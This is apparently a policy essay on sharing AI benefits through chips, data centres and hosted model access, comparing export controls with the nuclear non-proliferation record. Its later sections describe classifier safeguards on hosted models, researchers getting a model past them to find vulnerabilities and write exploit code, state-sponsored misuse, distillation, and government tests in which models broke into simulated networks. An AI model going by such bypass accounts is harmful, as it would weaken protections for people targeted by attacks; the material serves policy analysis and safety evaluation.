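The leader could offer cash instead of knowledge, and in some versions of the model that works. But under a cash deal the leader pulls further ahead with each discovery, which weakens the laggard's threat to resume the race until the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before the payments stop. Because the leader can foresee that too, they may never reach a deal. Cash is most likely to fail when basic discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard remains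 able to compete.

This complicates the recipient's condition, because a strong outside option, O, makes a recipient harder to win over but, in this model, also makes the supplier more reliable. Stafford and Trager do not model interface access, but they mention in a footnote that a leader could let the laggard use its technology this way without sharing how it works. By their logic, such access resembles cash, since the user may learn little that would help it compete if the leader ended the service. Countries that lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 were in roughly that position.

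Stafford and Trager also found that the deal can hold even when monitoring is poor. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret and is caught only if it causes an accident. It still has no incentive to cheat if the breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, which the laggard will mistake for cheating.

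The model's biggest omission is diffusion. In the model, accidents come only from research, so knowledge that the leader shares never causes harm, and d × H in the supplier's condition is close to zero. The harm from CIRUS, however, came from knowledge and equipment that the suppliers had already tested.

Most non-aligned states also could not race the United States or China to transformative AI, so under the model a leader has little reason to share benefits with them. A leader may want other things from them, such as a place to build data centres or a refusal to buy from its rival, but the leader then needs another reason to keep its promises. The model fits a deal between the two leading powers better than it fits the offers O'Keefe and Amodei had in mind.

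Stafford and Trager use the NPT as their test case. They argue that the nuclear powers offered civilian technology because several states were close to a bomb, and that most other states accepted because they were not too close. But in the model a single laggard has to meet both conditions, and the states that prompted the offer may not have been the ones that accepted it. Italy, Japan and South Korea probably met both conditions. India was close enough to prefer its own programme, as the model would predict.

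Stafford and Trager also answer the historian Dane Swango, who denies that the treaty was a trade. He points out that the United States had not committed itself to helping members and was willing to share technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the two superpowers' original draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and that the superpowers added the articles on peaceful technology from late 1967 because other governments demanded something in return. Their account persuasively explains what it took to get the treaty approved, but it is weaker evidence of what kept members from building bombs.

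### Objections to copying the IAEA

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, and many of them express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than international bodies can write rules, and private companies do much of the development. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. Governments also do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

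These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA, but they don't rule out benefit sharing. Most early nuclear aid bypassed the agency. Today, a government could offer another country chips or model access in return for a few promises that it can check without such an agency.

Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives writers a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. That warning applies to Amodei's coalition.

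Her conclusion is sensible, but her method favours it. She included only works that engage with the nuclear record and make recommendations for AI, so people who found the comparison useless were less likely to appear among the 43.

### Objections to the bargain itself

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a stronger case against the analogy. It describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Nuclear suppliers had plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them.

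This objection applies to benefit sharing as diplomacy whether or not an agency runs it, because it means that recipients have a good alternative to accepting the offer. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the year-old capability a supplier offers keeps getting cheaper for recipients to develop themselves.

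But the commentary makes nuclear control look easier than it was. It treats bomb material as a scarce natural resource, although states manufacture it, and Pakistan did so partly with ordinary industrial parts. Export controls on those parts delayed some buyers and failed to stop others. Chip controls may have similarly mixed results, but suppliers would still have something to offer while their lead lasts.

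Sharing model weights is a harder problem. Hatz cites a study by Sastry and colleagues that found no direct nuclear parallel to releasing trained weights. A country that received a reactor could not copy it overnight for its neighbours. This is a decisive argument against handing over the weights of a dangerous model, but it mostly doesn't apply to hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights.

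AI's generality also weakens the bargain. Nuclear suppliers could offer electricity and withhold the technology for making fuel. AI has no such division, since the same model can help with both a vaccine and a cyberattack. A company that hosts a model can filter requests, which is a little like selling a country electricity instead of a reactor. But filters make mistakes, and a government may not want a foreign company to read its requests.

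Private ownership of AI also limits what a government can promise. The US government controlled the enriched uranium it offered in the 1950s, but it does not own the leading AI models. It can stop a company from exporting a model, as it did with Mythos, but forcing a company to keep serving a poor country at a loss would be harder. A government's promise of access may therefore be less credible than its threat to remove it. O'Keefe nevertheless thought his scheme would probably work best if private firms did most frontier development, because governments regulate companies more readily than themselves.

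### Restricting capabilities instead of hardware

Another common objection is that AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material. When a recipient of nuclear aid promised not to make a bomb, everyone knew roughly what that meant. AI Frontiers adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. On this view, there is no clear point at which a country should stop.

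The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was not so clear either. India and its suppliers disagreed for years about whether a peaceful explosion counted as a weapon, and negotiators have set different enrichment limits in different deals. Governments chose those limits, guided partly by physics. They could also choose limits for AI, though they would have to revise them much more often.

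In a separate series on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author propose restricting dangerous capabilities instead of hardware. They fear that restricting chips would deepen the divide between blocs and might provoke an arms race. Their example is the "if-then commitment", which the Carnegie Endowment described in a 2024 primer. Developers agree in advance on precautions and on the capabilities that trigger them, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They may continue until an evaluation shows that a model has reached a trigger, and then they must take the precautions.

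This would leave harmless uses alone, and a country could keep the chips it needs for hospitals and banks. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities. Hatz and her co-author themselves say that reliably verifying the safety of advanced AI is very difficult. Evaluators also cannot test a model that a government keeps secret, whereas a large data centre is hard to hide.

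The proposal is incomplete as an offer to other countries. In exchange for restraint, it lets them go on developing AI, which is worth little to a country with no frontier developer. A supplier could adapt the proposal by using its triggers to decide what to share, releasing models below the triggers for download and hosting more capable ones itself. But recipients would then have less control over the hosted models, which are the ones they would want most.

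## Chips and data centres as the offer, 2025–2026

In January 2025, during President Biden's last full week in office, the US Commerce Department published a rule that sorted the world's countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, where "diffusion" meant the spread of AI in general, including the spread Washington wanted. The rule was an export control that also worked as a sharing scheme, because it set how much computing power each country could have and what its government could promise in order to get more. The Trump administration dropped it four months later and has since bargained mostly country by country.

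### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, divided countries into three groups in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The top group was the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Their companies could buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The bottom group was China, Russia and 20 other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau, and it stayed under strict limits. Every other country was in the middle group, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia but also Poland, Switzerland and Israel.

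The bureau rationed each middle country to chips totalling 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's score in these units is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The ration was therefore equal to about 50,000 H100s, which matches the estimate of roughly 50,000 high-end chips in the law firm Perkins Coie's note to clients, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

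A government could double its country's ration by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips, which was the closest the rule came to a nuclear cooperation agreement. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million units a year without a licence. A data-centre company from a middle country could apply to become a trusted operator, and if it passed a review of its security and its ties to countries such as China, it received a much larger allowance that did not count against its country's ration.

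Operators from the top group could get a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power within the top group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

| Allowance under the rule | Units | H100s, roughly | Operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation |
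|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's licence-free orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 0.05 × 10²⁶ |
| One middle country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| One trusted operator from a middle country, in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |

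The bureau put no new limits on hosted access or open-weight models. But it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would normally refuse one for a company from a middle country.

For most middle countries this was a generous offer. Fifty thousand H100s would have cost more than a billion dollars, and few governments planned to buy nearly that many. The limits mattered to a handful of countries, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia, that wanted to host data centres for the rest of the world.

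### What 50,000 chips can train

The bureau intended the ration to let buyers in middle countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The bureau set the threshold for the next generation of models at 10²⁶ training operations, and American officials expected that generation to make dangerous uses much easier. A simple calculation can show whether 50,000 H100s would have kept a country below that threshold.

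The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so 35 per cent is a reasonable share. A ninety-day run lasts about 7.78 million seconds.

> 50,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶

A country that put its whole ration into one cluster would therefore have passed 10²⁶ in about 67 days.

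In January 2025 that may not have looked alarming, because the bureau expected the leading developers to keep building much larger clusters. It set the trusted operators' allowances about twelve months behind the clusters it thought the best models would need. But in December 2026 Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. It attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. So by 2026 one middle country's ration was large enough, in raw operations, for the final training run of a frontier model. The control on weights would have failed too, because most of those Claude models were below its threshold.

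A country with 50,000 chips might still not have been able to build Claude, because the calculation covers only the final training run. It leaves out experiments, failed attempts and the chips needed to serve users afterwards. Anthropic still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A newcomer would also lack Anthropic's methods, so much of what holds it back is missing knowledge, which the ration did not control and which can spread through staff, publications and distillation.

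The problem grows with time. If the computing needed to train a given model falls tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ by the end of 2027. Fifty thousand H100s could train it in two days, and the 1,700 that a single buyer could import each year without a licence could train it in about two months.

A supplier could respond by lowering the cap. To keep a 90-day run below 10²⁵ operations, it would have to limit a country to about 3,700 H100s, which would leave it very little to offer. A fixed cap on chips therefore becomes less restrictive over time, and lowering it means taking back what the supplier promised. Nuclear suppliers had an easier job because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall tenfold every two years.

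### Why Washington dropped the rule

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that on 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and published advice on preventing smuggling in its place. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

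Nvidia had attacked the rule as soon as it came out. The European Commission complained that it restricted chip sales to the 17 EU members in the middle group but not to the ten in the top group. The Commerce Department explained that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

India had made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the nuclear powers kept it and its two classes of members. The Trump administration had little reason to defend a scheme it had inherited, especially when American companies wanted to sell the chips.

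The published rule did have one advantage for recipients. To make supply predictable, the bureau had set allowances for three years, so any middle country could see what it would get and on what terms. Once the administration stopped enforcing the rule, buyers in Brazil or Indonesia could import chips without a licence, in any quantity they could afford. Their governments gained better access without promising anything, and Washington gave up a source of leverage over some of the largest non-aligned states. Recipients also learned that a three-year American schedule could be dropped after four months, which lowers r, the reliability they can expect from the next one.

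The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the bureau formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026) reports that the bureau had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that the older licence requirement for Chinese companies applied to them wherever in the world they operated.

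### The Gulf deals

President Trump landed in Riyadh on the day the Commerce Department announced the rescission. Later that week, in Abu Dhabi, the United States and the Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a data-centre campus designed to use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that the Emirates might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Even if all the chips were H100s, each year's imports would be ten times a country's allocation under the old rule.

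The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 does at least two and a half times as much work per second as an H100, so each approval was equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. That is more than the dropped rule's standard limit for a whole country but slightly less than it would have allowed a trusted operator at the time.

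Microsoft said that month that its own data centres in the Emirates had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together those are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s.

In July 2026 the Emirates received much better terms. The Emirati government and certain approved companies can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. The bureau also moved the country into a more trusted group for military and dual-use goods. It cited the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The change did not include Saudi Arabia.

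In return, the Emirates promised mostly money. Under the 2025 framework, the country agreed to match its data centres at home with investment in American ones, and it had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and later raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion. Such totals tend to mix new projects with purchases that companies would have made anyway. In its July announcement, the bureau reported that the Emirates had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, but did not say how much the country had spent or how many chips had arrived.

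The best evidence that chips changed anyone's behaviour comes from before these deals. By early 2024, under American pressure, G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and begun removing Huawei equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April. G42 made these real concessions while the United States could still refuse to supply chips.

The July 2026 upgrade looks more like a reward for an existing partnership. As with the nuclear suppliers Fuhrmann studied, it is hard to tell how much the technology contributed to the friendship. The Emirates had also accepted the "gold standard" on nuclear fuel in 2009, so it is an unusually willing customer and a poor guide to how India or Brazil would respond.

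### The exports programme

The administration has tried to give all other countries a list of packages to choose from. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the program's first 33 groups of companies on 16 November 2026. Each group had to offer a full package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications.

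American commercial diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments as a "menu". Buyers of a listed package get faster export reviews, help from American officials and priority when the government refers projects for federal financing. A National SI Center at the Commerce Department is to be the main gateway for these exports.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. A sale that would have happened without the programme wins the supplier nothing in the bargain, so V is close to zero. The Salesforce package is a fair example. Salesforce says governments in over 30 countries already rely on its products, so it is hard to see what a foreign ministry would concede for the chance to buy more. A second phase,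 which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering a full package. That should increase sales, but it makes the criticism harder to answer.

The financing could matter more. India accepted inspectors at Tarapur partly because the American reactors came with a cheap loan, and a poor country that cannot pay for a data centre might concede more for credit than for a place on a list. Faster export reviews also became more valuable on the day Commerce named the consortia, when the bureau released a rule requiring licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Buyers in those countries had not needed licences before, so they may see the faster reviews as relief from a burden Washington had just imposed.

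### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that Kazakhstan joined in June 2026, began in December 2025. It is looser than the Gulf deals, and membership does not come with a fixed number of chips. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes its first sizeable aid project, announced in August 2026. The State Department wants to spend up to $50 million on digital credentials that would show where a shipment of chips, minerals or equipment came from and speed it through customs. The pilot is with Panama's ports and customs agencies.

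The sum is tiny compared with the price of a large data centre, but the design is sensible. Traders would have a reason to document their shipments because documented goods would move faster, much as customers who wanted American reactor fuel had to accept inspectors. A smuggler could still avoid the system by declaring the servers as something else or using a port outside it.

### Smuggling and resale

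Chips are much easier to hide than reactors. A server holding eight of them fits on a pallet and is worth several hundred thousand dollars. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is almost three times a country's ration under the Diffusion Rule, but it is very uncertain.

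Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The senators asked mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, sets out the case against Megaspeed, drawing partly on the New York Times. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly created Singapore owner took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7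 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions and bought chips without a licence, which it could do because it was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire thinks one of these customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls did not cover Chinese firms inside the United States. Huang told the senators that he could not be held accountable for who his customers sold to. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia was still investigating and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

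McGuire considers the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings could have established, but Huang did not supply it. Without that number, nobody can estimate d, the added chance of diffusion, which a supplier needs to know when deciding on the next offer. The IAEA could tell governments how much declared uranium a country held, but no agency keeps a similar account of exported chips.

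### Licences, vetting and location checks

Washington has relied on three main safeguards against smuggling, of which licences are the oldest. Licensing shows officials the buyer's name before the chips leave, but they still have to recognise when the buyer is a shell company. Until November 2026, they did not see sales to Singapore. The new rule requires a licence for sales to five more countries, including Singapore, unless the buyer is American-owned.

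Penalties for illegal exports can take years. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials illegally sent about $126 million of machinery to a blacklisted Chinese buyer through its Korean subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. It paid a $252 million penalty in February 2026, the maximum the law allowed.

Operator vetting tries to replace checks on each sale with trust in a known buyer. Under the Diffusion Rule, the government would have vetted operators, using security standards and an application covering a company's ties to China. After the rule was dropped, Nvidia still judged its own partners, and it certified Megaspeed. McGuire cites this to show the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies, which earn money from each sale they approve. Senators also blamed the government. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth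 Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asks why the government let Nvidia put national security at risk.

Location checks are the newest safeguard. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply received within one millisecond must come from within about 100 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai cannot appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, thousands of kilometres away.

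Nvidia has developed a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, although Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. A location check fails if the owner disconnects the chip. It also shows only where the chip is, not who is using it, so it would not have caught a data centre in Malaysia that worked mainly for a customer in Hangzhou.

American policy towards China makes these safeguards harder to defend abroad. Since January 2026 the bureau has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese buyers case by case. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The licence terms in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold to customers in the United States and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

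Supporters can point out that the newer Blackwell chips are much faster and that Congress may soon codify restrictions on selling them to China. Still, an Indonesian official might wonder why Jakarta should turn away Chinese customers for a chip that Washington will sell to China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, favours the simpler policy of exporting computing power widely, but not to China.

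### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country over the internet. The chips stay at their licensed location, so customs officers and location checks find nothing wrong. The Diffusion Rule would have barred top-group buyers using its licence-free route from renting outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Rental remained a large gap in export controls after the administration dropped the rule.

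The November 2026 rule partly closes this gap. A company now needs a licence to supply chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of performance to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if their owner has linked them to share work, and that those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

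The limit should work better against training than against smaller jobs such as running finished models or distillation. A Chinese developer could in theory reach 10²⁶ in the same period by renting just under the limit from each of fifty separate companies, but one training run spread over fifty unconnected sites would be very slow, and connecting the sites would bring them under the rule.

The data centre has to know who its customers are, but a customer may hide its owners, as Megaspeed allegedly did. The rule is also untested, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, rather than the bureau that has to enforce it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before.

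### If the host changes sides

The last route is a political change in the host country, which requires no smuggler or dishonest customer. The government may fall, quarrel with Washington or move closer to Beijing while the chips remain in its territory. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) warned that companies would build where power was cheap and officials were welcoming, and that such places might not stay aligned with the United States or be easy to insulate from China.

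This has not yet happened with a large AI data centre. The closest nuclear example is Iran, where the American research reactor and the people trained to use it remained after the Shah fell. Chips lose value faster than reactors, because newer ones overtake them within a few years and a hostile owner would struggle to get spare parts. But a few years could be long enough, since the 35,000 GB300s that Humain or G42 may buy could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than six weeks.

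The 7 per cent limit in the Diffusion Rule addressed this risk directly by preventing an American company from placing much of its computing power in any one foreign country. In the Emirates, the main protection is that American companies were to own most of the chips. Ownership helps against theft by a customer, but much less against a government that controls the building and the electricity. Kissinger made a similar point about shared reprocessing plants.

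An off switch inside the chip would give the supplier a stronger defence. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit it. Hosts would also have reason to object, since Washington could use the switch in a dispute unrelated to misuse. In 2026, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models without accusing the foreign users of breaking any promise. A Chinese supplier could advertise chips without an off switch.

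## Access to frontier models as the offer, 2026

A company that rents out a model over the internet keeps the weights and can cut off a customer it no longer trusts, so it does not need an off switch inside a chip. Supplying reactor fuel is the closest nuclear equivalent, but an operator whose deliveries stop can keep running for a while on the fuel already in the reactor.

American companies had sold access to frontier models abroad for years as ordinary business. It became a diplomatic matter in 2026, when the newest models were so good at breaking into computers that the companies, and then the US government, began choosing who could use them. In June the government cut off every foreign user of two models at once. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

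### What a host can control

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and only vetted organisations could use it, mainly to defend their own software.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards for the model. Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like help with an attack. When they block a request, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets slightly past them will usually reach something harmless. It also keeps customers' data for thirty days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on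 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this rule has a real downside with customers. If a foreign ministry used Fable 5, an American company would store its questions for a month.

### Misuse, distillation and theft

Some of a model's capability can spread even if its host keeps the weights, most simply when a customer misuses the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A host can close such accounts once it notices them, but this only limits the damage.

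Distillation is slower, because a rival developer has to collect a very large number of answers, but the supplier can't switch off the resulting model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of copying its models this way. Any one question may look like normal use, so the host has to look for patterns across many customers. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5's safeguards pass some suspicious requests to the weaker model. Opening the service to more countries makes distillation harder to detect, because the host knows less about its new customers.

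Theft of the weights would be the worst case, because the thief would be free of all these controls and, as Just Security points out, could study the weights to build a competitor. Serving foreign customers from the United States adds little to this risk because they don't need a copy of the weights. But to run a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a company has to put a copy there. The security of that copy then depends partly on the government that controls the building, which was also the weakness of exporting chips.

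### Zero Energy

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have shown how much capability the safeguards have to block. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

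In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series OpenAI previewed in June, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

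The test was easier than a real attack, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that protect the public version, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated the result. Those safeguards are now most of what separates a public service from a system that can break into a fairly well-defended company for less than the price of a dinner for two. H, the harm from a dangerous diffusion, rose quickly in 2026, and suppliers of hosted access rely on classifiers to keep d low.

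### Project Glasswing

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In April it gave the model to about fifty organisations that maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix security holes before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and predicts that many other companies will have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

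The first partners were all American. Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recounts hearing foreign diplomats complain about this in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on the organisation's software could affect over 100 million people.

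Anthropic didn't name the new partners, but the Financial Times reported that they included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026). The newspaper also listed 14 of the countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. Most are American allies, but the list also includes India and neutral Switzerland. The European Union negotiated separate access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, in early June.

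Glasswing shared a very valuable capability, but it was hardly a diplomatic bargain. No government had to admit inspectors or turn away Chinese suppliers, and a private company chose the recipients by how much damage an attack on them could do. The United States still stood to gain, because Americans use the same software. Sharing satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions likewise benefits the supplier even if the recipient promises nothing.

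### The order of 12 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

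The letter did not explain the government's security concern, which turned out to be that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

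On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not restore anyone's access to Fable 5.

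On 30 June the department withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses and misuse, and to set aside computing power for government tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for foreign members of Glasswing.

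Washington restored access without asking foreign governments for any commitment, and all the concessions came from Anthropic. The episode also showed that cutting off access selectively was much harder than it had seemed. A host that wants to cut off one country's users, or one group of them, has to cut off everybody unless it can identify them.

### Is access an export?

Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country, such as machines, software and technical plans. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The June letter extended this idea to people who type a question and read the answer.

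The department used its power to tell an individual company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep exports away from military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, treating a model as a controlled item and treating access to it as an export are both new. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing, controlled only model weights.

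The department's past opinions are the most awkward evidence against the theory. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the department said merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. Fable's users never see its weights or code. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that authority. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order also applied to civilians in other countries, such as France.

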